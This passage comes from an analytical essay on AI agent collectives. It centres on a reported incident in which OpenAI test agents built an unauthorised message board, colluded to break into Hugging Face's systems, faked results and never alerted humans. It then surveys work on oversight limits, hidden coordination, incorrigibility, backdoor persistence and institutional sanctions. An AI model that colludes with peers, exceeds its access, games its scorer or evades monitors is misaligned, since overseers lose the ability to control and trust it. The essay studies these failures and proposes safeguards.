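Some agents then put the group's project above even their own scores, volunteering for experiments that would probably end their runs but might teach the others something about the scorer. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget left. Others urged it on, and it concluded that its own chances were probably close to zero anyway, writing "Sacrifice rational." Another remarked that it had drifted away from its original task. The group's aim stayed narrow, however, so this case is mixed evidence for Anderson's claim that rogue collectives tend to become more ambitious.

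### What the attackers wanted

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new members. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
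| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out a job another agent had assigned | 25 |
| To restart the program it had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The accounts conflict less than they first seem to, because the record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it. Wijk and colleagues accept that the two motives were often hard to separate.

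Many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and took no part. In the most revealing case, an agent decided against sending an email while its group was breaking into a company's servers. The agent had gained the use of somebody's email account and considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked the other agents for consent and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulative.

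This is hard to explain if the agents had no regard for outsiders, but one would expect it from a tradeoff proxy. The email was one option among many, so even a weak scruple could rule it out, but the attack had become the group's main project, and scruples rarely stopped anyone from taking part.

The incident is also consistent with agents being aligned only in some situations. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when their task was harder and when they reasoned for longer. An agent with an easy task could pass honestly, so it had no need to take part.

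It is less clear whether the agents were corrigible. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what agents did and thought, and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority. But when Hugging Face cancelled the passwords they were using, some of the remaining agents simply waited or told the others that access was gone. The agents clearly failed to seek correction, but nobody told them to stop during the attack, so we don't know whether they would have obeyed.

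### Whether one agent would have attacked alone

There is good evidence that some members were misbehaving before they met. On 8 May, before the message board existed, an agent in training had a task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried to get around the restrictions on internet access and failed. Anderson notes that in July, the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

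The agents on the board were therefore a selected group. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% of them were on the board and less than 4% joined the attack. The fact that 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board attacked does not show that most agents will attack a company if others invite them.

Training had probably encouraged these habits. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, tampering with the surrounding systems and unauthorised communication. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more common during one training run that contributed to the model. The incident is therefore a poor example of well-aligned members forming a misaligned collective.

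Agents still influenced one another. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face and another posted it for everyone to use. The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Conformity could explain some of this rise, but so could the fact that the attack now looked likely to work. OpenAI describes a clearer case of influence, in which an agent paused after reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

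A lone agent also could not have made some of the agents' discoveries. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't learn from what the scorer does next, but other agents can learn from it if the first agent arranges for a report to reach them. Wijk and colleagues think that even very long runs by agents of similar ability would probably not have achieved some of the same results, but they find it hard to tell how much the coordination helped overall, since agents also quarrelled, spread false theories and ruined one another's work.

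Being in a group can change which actions seem worthwhile to an agent without changing its values. Suppose an agent considers attacking an outside company half as bad as one agent failing, and expects the attack to raise an agent's chance of passing by one percentage point. If only it would benefit, the expected gain is a hundredth of a pass, so it doesn't attack. If the results would help 700 agents equally, and it cares about their marks as much as its own, the expected gain is seven passes, so it attacks. An aversion to attacking that is strong enough to restrain an agent working alone may therefore be far too weak to restrain a member of a group that shares what it learns.

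Real agents probably cared less about one another than this. Only 21 of the 100 new attackers mentioned helping others. But sharing information takes almost no effort, so even a modest concern for hundreds of other agents could outweigh a scruple that would have prevailed over concern for just one.

A fair test would give the same model the same impossible tasks, with and without a message board, and count the attacks on outsiders. Vaid's experiments came close to this, and some models were strongly affected when a teammate's cheat was accepted. Wijk and colleagues could not run such a test on the main model in the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

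Erasing a collective's messages may not be enough to restore it once it has gone wrong. OpenAI erased an earlier message board that agents had built, in early July while repairing its systems, but agents launched a few days later built a new one. In De Marzo and colleagues' groups, a shift in opinion persisted through the opinions agents saw around them, so clearing those away might have ended it. But OpenAI had trained its research model while the earlier board was in use, so the habit may have survived in the model's weights, which erasing messages doesn't change.

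### Gaps in the evidence on the attack

OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its products have, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. According to Anderson, the monitoring systems were disabled and the models had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely to refuse requests to hack. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often OpenAI's products would act similarly. In preliminary tests after the attack, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that its coding product uses, and their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and a tendency measured in agents that work alone might be higher in agents that urge one another on.

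Some monitoring still worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a second alert in early July didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. People had evidence of the collective two weeks before the main attack, so better detection alone might not have prevented the attack.

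The independent investigation has its own limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and agreed its questions, which left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well the safeguards had worked. The period covered ended on 13 July, six days before agents gained full control of a group of computers that OpenAI uses for research. Only OpenAI has described that incident in detail. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note it.

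The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. About 5% of the attackers had run on the same model. The model's summaries were often uncritically favourable to the attackers, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. The attackers had also faked results in at least 7% of the transcripts, though all the fakes found were small and obvious tests. The totals for agents and messages are fairly reliable because they depend little on interpretation, but the agents' motives are less certain.

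OpenAI's technical report is even harder to check on this point. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, complains that the report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's shorter statement quotes some of it, but OpenAI chose which parts to quote.

### Agents that yield too little or too much

The fight over the program and the attack on Hugging Face need nearly opposite fixes. The agents rewriting the program held on to their own tasks too stubbornly, while some of OpenAI's agents gave up theirs too easily when others asked. Training agents to defer to their peers would probably have reduced the sabotage, but it might have brought more agents into the attack. Anderson also raises the reverse problem, that agents trained to resist pressure from other agents may become harder for people to correct.

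OpenAI trains its models to exchange information through an official tool when several agents share a task. It believes the models generalised from this and began to collaborate in settings where they were supposed to work alone.

The problem doesn't seem to be confined to one developer. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce with its copies, but Anderson reports that in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that were meant to be separate. In the same tests, Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute's case seems less serious than OpenAI's, but it suggests that a model skilled at making peace with other agents may also cooperate with them when people don't want it to.

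## Arguments that alignment cannot survive past the thresholds

OpenAI eventually stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Pessimists expect people to lose this ability as collectives grow, so that no collective beyond a certain point can stay aligned. Crossing a formal threshold can't be what causes this, since a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations is about as easy to control as one trained with slightly fewer. The pessimistic case concerns the oversight threshold, and its strongest version goes like this:

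1. No overseer can follow everything the collective does.
2. Training reaches the members but not their interaction.
3. Selection favours goals and habits that spread, whatever people want.
4. A collective that has gone wrong stays wrong.
5. Therefore, the collective will eventually become misaligned and stay that way.

Training and selection are supposed to explain how the collective goes wrong. Poor oversight explains why nobody notices in time, and the fourth premise explains why the problem lasts.

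### No overseer can follow the whole

Five hundred agents can take far more actions than one reviewer can read, and they may hide some of what they do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments by Kale and colleagues in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew they were being monitored, and experiments by Motwani and colleagues in which agents hid their coordination inside innocent-looking messages.

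However, people already govern many things that nobody follows in full, such as large banks and the wheat market. Regulators set limits, demand records and inspect samples, and overseers of agents could do the same. If a reviewer checks a random 2% of actions and an attack takes 200 actions, there is a 98% chance that the reviewer checks at least one of the attack's actions.

Sampling works less well if reviewers don't recognise the sampled actions as part of an attack. If the attackers split the work into harmless-looking pieces, so that only one action in 20 looks suspicious, the chance of catching the attack falls to 18%. If the harm takes a single action, the chance is at most 2%. Overseers would have to prevent such harm by limiting what agents can do.

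Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that AI overseers, which could read everything at machine speed, would need oversight themselves. An overseer much weaker than the system it watches will have blind spots, while one that is equally capable raises the same doubts as the system itself. Adding a third system to watch the second doesn't help, because the last overseer is always unchecked.

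This is a good argument against certainty but a weaker one against oversight. Checking is often easier than doing, so a simple program can confirm that an agent has changed only its own files. Gumbau Mezquita's proof also assumes that every overseer rewrites its own program, which people could choose not to allow. A fixed overseer could still be wrong, but its faults wouldn't change from week to week.

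A different weakness of the comparison with firms and markets is that they are slow. Anyone could always flood a public office with hundreds of applications, but few did because it took so much work. Großmann points out that many institutions depend on this kind of friction, and AI removes it. People may not need to follow everything a collective does to govern it, but they will probably need faster methods than those they use to govern each other.

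### Training reaches members, not their interaction

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) and Großmann both argue that aligning each member of a group doesn't guarantee that the group is aligned. Großmann adds that the same problem recurs when the group deals with companies, governments and other groups. He cites a study by Nakamura and colleagues in which agents shared a cooperative objective and weren't told to collude. Private communication could still lead them to pursue conflicting goals and do worse as a group, although agents that discussed colluding didn't always do it.

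The premise fairly describes how developers have mostly trained models, but developers aren't limited to that approach. Claude Opus 4.5 already behaved nearly as well in groups as alone in two of three settings. Developers can also train agents in groups. When OpenAI trained its agents to share information, the training seems to have affected how they interacted, though not in the way OpenAI wanted.

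According to Anderson, the only group training that laboratories have publicly described is training sub-agents to work for an orchestrator. He expects more complex kinds to follow, each with its own hazards. Agents with a tight limit on how much they can write may develop terse messages that people can't read. If developers reward each agent for its share of the result, agents may claim false credit or hide their work so that others can't steal it. An AI grader that penalises such behaviour won't solve the problem while the behaviour still earns rewards, because agents have a reason to do it more subtly or to collude against the grader.

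Developers also can't train every group of agents that might form. A marketplace with 20 kinds of agents has 42,504 possible groups of five, allowing repeats. But developers can't train a single model on every possible request either, and they rely on it to generalise from the requests it has seen. Pessimists have to show that cooperation generalises much worse than other skills, and nobody has tested that properly.

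### Selection favours what spreads

Anderson argues that processes he calls formation, drift and selection will tend to give rogue collectives more ambitious goals than the agents they form from.

Groups start to form when agents get stuck. An ambitious goal takes more computing power, intelligence and access than a modest one, so an agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone and more likely to persuade or coerce others into helping. Suppose 990 of 1,000 agents have modest goals and get stuck 1% of the time, while the other ten have ambitious goals and get stuck 90% of the time. On average, about ten modest agents and nine ambitious ones will look for help, so the ambitious agents are 1% of the population but nearly half of those trying to form a group. If better models get stuck on modest goals only 0.1% of the time, but on ambitious ones as often as before, the ambitious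 agents' share rises to 90%. Anderson expects this kind of trend as capabilities improve.

Drift happens inside an existing group. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, ambitious goals are more likely to spread because they give their holders more reason to seek influence. Anderson considers this more speculative and says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily than modest ones when agents try equally hard to spread them.

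Selection works on whole groups, because anything that destroys some rogue collectives, whether deliberate monitoring or a chance repair, leaves the most persistent ones. Anderson gives the example of the message board that OpenAI's agents rebuilt after OpenAI cleared it. He expects the survivors to be more covert and persistent, and therefore more ambitious. Accounts of these incidents may also enter the training data of later models and make them more inclined to form swarms, although he doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect.

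He concedes that the attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence for his account. The agents mainly sought one another out after getting stuck, as he predicts, but they kept to the modest goal of passing a test. They also seem to have been stuck for a different reason, since many of their tasks were probably impossible. A large rogue collective can therefore form around a modest goal. Developers might prevent some such collectives by rewarding agents for reporting that a task can't be done.

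The weakest step in Anderson's account is the one from persistence to ambition. An ambitious collective does more, so people are more likely to notice it. If half of all rogue collectives attack outsiders and half only swap answers, and developers catch 90% of the attackers and 10% of the others, then only 10% of the survivors after one round are attackers. Monitoring could therefore select for modest goals, provided that ambitious collectives aren't much better at hiding.

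Selection also needs a way for habits to pass from one agent to the next. On OpenAI's systems, the message board carried them between runs. Agents that modify themselves would have more ways to pass habits on. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites a demonstration by Shao and colleagues that such agents can become less safe through changes to their weights, memory, tools or ways of working.

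The best objection to the premise is that people do much of the selecting. Developers choose which models to train further and release, and customers choose which to pay for, as farmers choose which animals to breed. To persist, a harmful behavior has to spread faster than people remove it. This is reassuring only if the people choosing are also the people harmed. When a pricing agent colludes, shoppers pay higher prices, but its owner earns more and may well buy another.

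### A collective that has gone wrong stays wrong

The best evidence for this premise is the persistence De Marzo and colleagues found in groups of conforming agents. If the pressure to conform comes from the group, correcting a few members won't help, because the others will pull them back.

But members that share weights are much easier to correct than people. A developer with 1,000 copies of a model can retrain it once and replace every copy the same day, while a company with 1,000 dishonest employees has to persuade or replace them one at a time. Retraining could also correct a group that conformity was keeping on the wrong side. In the earlier example with conformity of β = 2, raising every member's bias from 0.2 to 0.3 would let the group recover, even if each agent initially saw a large majority on the wrong side.

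The same feature makes a faulty update more dangerous. Suppose each retraining has a 1% chance of going wrong. Retraining 1,000 different models separately would leave about ten faulty members, and the rest might notice them. A single update for 1,000 copies will probably cause no faults, but it has a 1% chance of making every copy faulty. Developers can reduce this risk by updating a few copies first, but a small trial would miss a fault that appears only when most members share it.

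An update may also fail to remove the habit it targets. Großmann cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which deceptive behaviour that they had deliberately trained into models survived several kinds of further training. Even a successful update doesn't change notes, shared memories or message boards, so people may have to clear those too. And if a collective combines models from four companies, it needs four updates, and perhaps nobody can order all of them.

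### Keeping alignment and restoring it

Limited oversight, incomplete training and selection would all make it hard to keep a collective aligned. But the claim that people can't realign it afterwards depends only on the fourth premise.

Whether people can correct a misaligned collective matters more the longer they rely on it. If a collective goes wrong once a month and people always correct it within an hour, it is misaligned about 0.14% of the time. Another collective might go wrong only once a century on average, but nobody could correct it when it did. The second would be the better choice for a week's work, but the first would be better to depend on indefinitely, as long as an hour of misbehaviour can't do irreparable harm, such as killing someone or stealing data.

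Tests of how agents behave now may be poor evidence of whether people could correct them later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, consider agents that can rewrite parts of their own learning process. Such an agent might gradually give less weight to human correction while improving at its task and passing every safety test. If each rewrite reduced the effect of a correction by 10%, the same correction would have about an eighth of its original effect after 20 rewrites.

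They call the end of this process "structural incorrigibility", where the agent doesn't resist correction but no longer changes in response to it. Beyond some point, more feedback may not help. They support this with theory and a small simulation, not with evidence from deployed agents. They suggest measuring how much an agent changes in response to a batch of corrections, and reserving part of its capacity to learn for future corrections.

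An agent that can no longer learn from people needn't be a permanent problem. If its developer has kept an earlier copy and still controls the computers, the developer can restore that copy, however much the current agent has changed. The developer would lose any improvements made since then and would need to know roughly when the trouble started. In a collective, the developer would also have to stop the other members from passing the same problem to the restored agent.

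### Whether control is impossible in principle

The four premises mostly describe practical difficulties. To prove that control is impossible, one would have to show that every collective of a certain kind must eventually escape it, including collectives nobody has thought of yet. One would also have to specify how capable and independent the collective must remain, because a collective whose agents all switch themselves off is safe.

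The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is one of the best-known defenders of the impossibility claim. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments from podcast interviews into their premises. Yampolskiy's argument comes out roughly as follows:

- AI systems will keep improving and will eventually modify themselves.
- Guaranteeing permanent safety would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.
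- Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
- Formal verification never gives complete certainty, least of all for a system that can change itself and store parts of its code elsewhere.
- An existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.

These premises support the conclusion that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but not that disaster is certain or even likely. Airliners also run on software that nobody can guarantee is bug-free, but most bugs don't cause crashes. Whether a bug in an AI system would be fatal depends on whether people could recover from it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative AIs much as filters block spam. Koçak and colleagues, who compare his argument with Yampolskiy's, find that both men consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about forecasts and causes,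 including whether failures are recoverable.

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to programs that rewrite themselves. The theorem, from 1953, implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is safe, unless "safe" covers all behaviour or none. He proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will stay the same after rewriting. The proof assumes, among other things, that the rewriting turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

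He then concludes that even if people know a program is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether it will still be safe after the next rewrite. His own example is a counterexample. In it, a safe program is one that answers every input, and rewriting makes a program answer at most one input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" would be right about all of them. The conclusion does hold for some other kinds of rewriting, so the mistake can probably be fixed.

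A more important reply, which also applies to Nayebi's similar proof, is that designers don't need an algorithm that works for every program. They could let members of a collective change only in ways that have been proved safe. They would then have to reject many harmless changes, which Gumbau Mezquita counts as a loss of generality. He accepts, though, that his result doesn't show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe. The proofs would also guarantee safety only if their assumptions about the world were true. Großmann makes this point about Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a program that checks whether an AI system meets the specification according to the model.

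*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a society of agents can't keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay safe at the same time. In the paper's model, the agents train on a limited sample of their own output. Suppose a certain safe behaviour makes up one output in 10,000, and each round of training uses 10,000 outputs. There is a 37% chance that the behaviour doesn't appear in the sample, and then nothing in that round directly maintains it. In an experiment with small models, the harmfulness of one system's answers to harmful requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale over 20 rounds.

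The experiment shows that safety can decline in isolation, though these agents were already giving fairly harmful answers under attack. The mathematics doesn't show that this decline is inevitable, because the inequality behind the argument implies only that an isolated system can't gain information about human values. The system could keep all the information it has, for example by storing an unchanged copy of its original model and consulting it. The claim also requires complete isolation, which people can avoid. Wang, Li and colleagues themselves suggest having an outside verifier filter the training data, or regularly comparing the agents with the original model and rolling them back if they have drifted too far.

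A more sweeping theory holds that safe control is "impossible in principle" for AI systems that form a self-sufficient machine ecosystem. *Substrate Needs Convergence* argues that such an ecosystem would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. The theory has roughly these premises:

- The machines come to maintain and reproduce all their parts without people.
- The parts vary, and those whose effects help them persist and multiply become more common. As *the convergent dynamic we missed* explains, this selection comes from outside and doesn't require the machines to have any particular goal.
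- The conditions that favour machines are deadly to living things.
- No form of control can hold this process back forever.

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the theory without endorsing it and asks for reasoned responses. Most of the dispute is over the last premise. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues that any barrier protecting living things would have to be perfect forever, because machines that got through a single hole would then multiply.

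One reply is that digital copying can be extremely accurate. If each of five copies of a piece of data has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about once in 100 million times. Selection then has little variation to act on. But accurate copying protects only the machines' code, and the machines may still affect their surroundings in ways that nobody measures. A capable, aligned system might still notice harmful trends and act against them. To rule this out, defenders of the theory would have to prove that harm always grows faster than any system can find and repair it. Showing that control is incomplete isn't sufficient, because incomplete control may be enough for safety.

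An imperfect barrier can also have a good chance of lasting forever. If its chance of failing stays at 1% each month, it has about a 30% chance of surviving ten years and will certainly fail eventually. If the monthly chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that it never fails is about 79%. Whether people could reduce the risk that quickly while AI systems become more capable is a practical question. Großmann doubts that approximate alignment is good enough, because rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, and may spread through copying. But he takes this as a reason to treat safety as continual work, not as proof that control is hopeless.

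## Rules and institutions for keeping a collective aligned

Human organisations also need continual work to keep them safe, and most of that work doesn't try to change people's values. A bank requires a second signature on large payments, keeps records that clerks can't alter and sends in auditors, so that it doesn't have to rely on every clerk being honest. Several researchers want to align collectives of AI agents in the same way, through rules for how the agents interact as well as through each agent's values.

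Reid and colleagues think the comparison between AI collectives and human organisations partly holds. A company can give each agent only the permissions its role needs, stop any single agent from both starting and approving an important action, and keep audit trails. But some human practices depend on facts about people that don't hold for agents. A failure among agents can spread faster than anyone can intervene, and one flaw can recur in every copy. Dismissal and legal liability don't deter an agent that exists for an hour. Reid and colleagues conclude that overseers will have to rely more on limits built into the system and less on staff reporting problems to a manager.

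### Safeguards for an economy of agents

Tomašev and colleagues, who put forward the patchwork AGI hypothesis, propose that agents trade in a supervised market. They don't expect any one safeguard to be enough, so they recommend four layers: the market's design, minimum standards for each agent, active monitoring and outside regulation. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one attack in ten, and they fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past them all. If they share a blind spot, as many as one in ten could get through. AI monitors, AI judges and traders that all run on the same model might well share a blind spot.

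The market's boundary is meant to contain dangerous capabilities and block manipulation from outside. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), on which the proposal builds, classifies such markets by how permeable this boundary is, and says that high-risk sectors may have to test agents in a sealed market first. Because a sealed market can't do much useful work, Tomašev and colleagues prefer a permeable one in which designers define, monitor and gate every channel, and people approve outputs with serious consequences. They accept that each useful channel is also a possible escape route, and that the people approving outputs may be too slow or may fall for manipulation. Designers also can't assume that an intended boundary will hold, since OpenAI intended the agents that attacked Hugging Face to have no internet access.

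Prices and fees can discourage agents from harming others. If an agent fills a shared database with near-duplicates, everyone else's searches get worse, so the market could charge more for an entry the more it resembles existing ones. A tiny fee on every interaction would discourage floods of messages. Anthropic's agents once sent 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. At a hundredth of a cent each, those requests would have cost $240, or about $2 per accepted job. Such charges deter only agents, or owners, that care about the money.

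A market can also reward recklessness, because safety checks take time and computing power, and careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates that buyers can see and will pay extra for. They concede that it may not yet be possible to price the risks of complicated actions accurately, and that capable agents will look for ways to exploit the prices.

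Circuit breakers, borrowed from stock exchanges, are designed for failures that spread quickly. If transactions surge or one group of agents takes an unusual share of the resources, the market automatically slows the agents involved or, in the worst case, pauses all nonessential activity, without waiting for a person to react. A related safeguard divides the market into compartments, so that agents that run code must go through a slow, monitored gateway to reach agents that hold data. This should make it harder for a group to gain capabilities faster than its overseers can respond.

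Reputation protects agents from partners that have cheated before. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to its legal owner, and the link would extend to any agents it helps create. Agents that breach trust would lose access to the market. Without the link to an owner, an expelled agent could come back under a new name, and if that name cost $5, losing the old one couldn't deter any fraud worth more than $5. For important tasks, agents would also pay a deposit, which they would forfeit if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently.

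Auditing is meant to identify which agents caused a harm when hundreds contributed to it. The market would record every transaction in a log that agents can add to but not edit, and investigators could trace the harm back through it. The log has to include results as well as messages, because sellers can coordinate without communicating, as they seem to have done in Anthropic's pricing game. But copies of one model may make the same choice independently, so an auditor who treated every match as collusion would accuse many innocent agents.

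Human overseers and AI monitors would look for failures that no rule anticipates. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene, and testers who attack whole collectives instead of one agent at a time. An order to stop would have to reach every piece of work that an agent had passed on to others, since its sub-agents can carry on after it shuts down.

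Their paper proposes these safeguards without testing them, and says that many are not yet fully developed.

### How sanctions change what agents gain

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, turn part of this programme into something definite enough to test. Their framework has three parts:

- The governance graph lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the permitted moves between them, including ways back to good standing.
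- The manifest is a public file that states the rules, the evidence that counts as a violation and the penalty.
- The Governance Engine enforces the manifest. One program, the Oracle, looks for violations in public records, and another, the Controller, imposes the sanctions. Human regulators can inspect what both have done.

The rules follow a grammar devised by Crawford and Ostrom, who studied how human institutions work. A full rule specifies who must or must not do what, under which conditions, and the penalty for breaking it. A statement without a penalty is only a norm. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and written instructions give agents norms, which an agent may drop when they get in the way of its goal.

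Sanctions are supposed to remove an agent's reason for breaking the rules. If an agent gets u from an action and the institution imposes a sanction S, the agent is left with u − S. In the undersea-cable crisis described earlier, if one AI system acts, the other gets 3 by acting too and 2 by waiting. A fine of 1.5 for acting without permission lowers the 3 to 1.5. Waiting is then best for each system whatever the other does, so the bad equilibrium disappears without any change to either system's values.

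This assumes that the institution catches every violation. If it catches one with probability p in each round, and breaking the rule is worth an extra Δπ a round, the sanction has to satisfy

pS ≥ Δπ

For example, a seller that gains $100 a round from collusion and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught each round will collude for four rounds on average and gain $400. A penalty of less than that won't deter it.

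Pierucci and colleagues also claim that institutions are easier to verify than agents. Among 500 agents there are 124,750 pairs that might interact badly, too many to check, but the graph stays the same however many agents it governs. The claim is only partly right, because someone still has to check that the penalties exceed the gains from breaking the rules, and those gains can grow with the group. An attack that isn't worthwhile for one agent may be worthwhile for 700 that share the results, so a penalty that was once large enough may become too small as the group grows.

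The two proposals differ on secrecy. Pierucci and colleagues want the whole manifest to be public, which makes sense because a threat deters only those who know about it. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide what triggers an investigation, since agents would otherwise stay just below the limit. Tax authorities combine the two approaches by publishing the law and the penalties but not their reasons for auditing a particular person. With AI agents, secrecy may carry an extra risk. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how a scorer would check their work, because they feared a check that didn't exist.

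### An experiment on collusion

A companion paper from the same group, with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tests the framework in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by an AI agent, made the same two goods. The agents saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities, market shares and profits, and kept private notes, but couldn't send each other messages. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that agents in such a market soon divide it between them, each mostly making the good it can produce more cheaply.

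The experiment compared three regimes. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion. In the third, the Governance Engine warned firms, fined them 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (and at least $200), and could suspend them from the market. Each round, the agents also received a notice of their standing and advice on how to recover it. Three models played against copies of themselves and against one another, which made six pairings. Each pairing was run 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. A score from 0 to 4 measured how much more specialised the firms were, and how much more one firm dominated each good, than under ordinary competition.

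| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Enforced rules lowered the average score for all six pairings. The written ban had very little effect. When GPT-5 Mini played against itself, the score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Using different models may protect a collective from shared mistakes, but it doesn't seem to prevent this kind of collusion.

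The threat of sanctions alone didn't deter the agents. The institution had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. The agents seem to have learned mostly from being penalised. They may also have learned from the notices, which gave them fresh feedback every round, whereas the ban never changed. Running the market with the notices but without the fines would show how much the fines contributed.

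A bigger problem is that the score doesn't measure harm to buyers. With the demand and costs that Lin and colleagues used, competing firms would charge about 63 for each good and earn about 1,440 each per round. If each firm had one good to itself and produced the most profitable amount, the price would be 70 and each would earn 1,800. Lin and colleagues found that firms often settled near 80 units of one good and 5 of the other, which the score would count as severe collusion. But at those quantities the price is 57.5, lower than the competitive price, so buyers do better and the firms earn slightly less than they would by competing.

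So some of the collusion the institution suppressed may have been harmless. Firms' profits were 16% lower under enforced rules than under no rules, which suggests that buyers gained something, although fines account for part of the drop. The experiment is good evidence that enforced penalties change the behaviour they target and that a written ban may not, but it is weaker evidence that anyone benefited.

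### Whether a collective is easier to govern than one system

The Oracle could do its job because the firms' decisions were public. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that this visibility may make a collective easier to govern than a single AGI, whose workings are hidden inside one model. Ngo had already compared the two in *AGIs as collectives*, assuming that both could do the same amount of intellectual work.

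The collective's main advantage, in his view, is that people might be able to follow its thinking. Its members need a common language, while the modules of a single AGI, trained together, may develop specialised ways of communicating. People could also limit how much the members send one another. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that found an unauthorised message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Someone reading one a minute, 40 hours a week, would need 29 weeks to read them all. If each agent had been limited to ten, it would have taken five weeks.

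In the comments under *AGIs as collectives*, Donald Hobson points out that limiting how much agents can send each other might make them send only what matters most. But it would also reward them for compressing their messages, and perfectly compressed text looks like random noise to anyone without the key. Requiring messages to follow a standard form might avoid some of this, because agents would have less freedom to invent a code. Both limits work only on channels that people control, and OpenAI's agents had built their own channels.

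Other differences are less favourable to the collective. Retraining it may be harder than retraining a single AGI, because it isn't obvious which members were responsible when the group succeeds or fails. An agent that starts to learn a useful skill may get in the others' way at first, lower the group's reward and so learn to give the skill up. Ngo thinks a collective's rules would be easier to redesign than a single AGI's modules, but adds that the collective might redesign them itself. Hobson sees no evidence that an AGI's internal structure has to be hard to change. Members with different goals might make the collective less single-minded, or competition between them might push it towards dangerous behaviour.

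Ngo doesn't reach a verdict, but expects how the members are trained to matter more than whether there is one system or many. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asks what he means by "safer". Ngo replies that the main arguments for AI being dangerous rely on properties like agency and unbounded goals, so a system with less of these should be less dangerous. Dai thinks that most kinds of AGI, including those with little agency, are probably unsafe, and that only a few specific designs would lead to a good future. The two are partly answering different questions. Readable messages and a limited channel help people notice and stop problems, which is valuable even if these measures don't give the collective the right goals.

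### Values that nobody wrote into the rules

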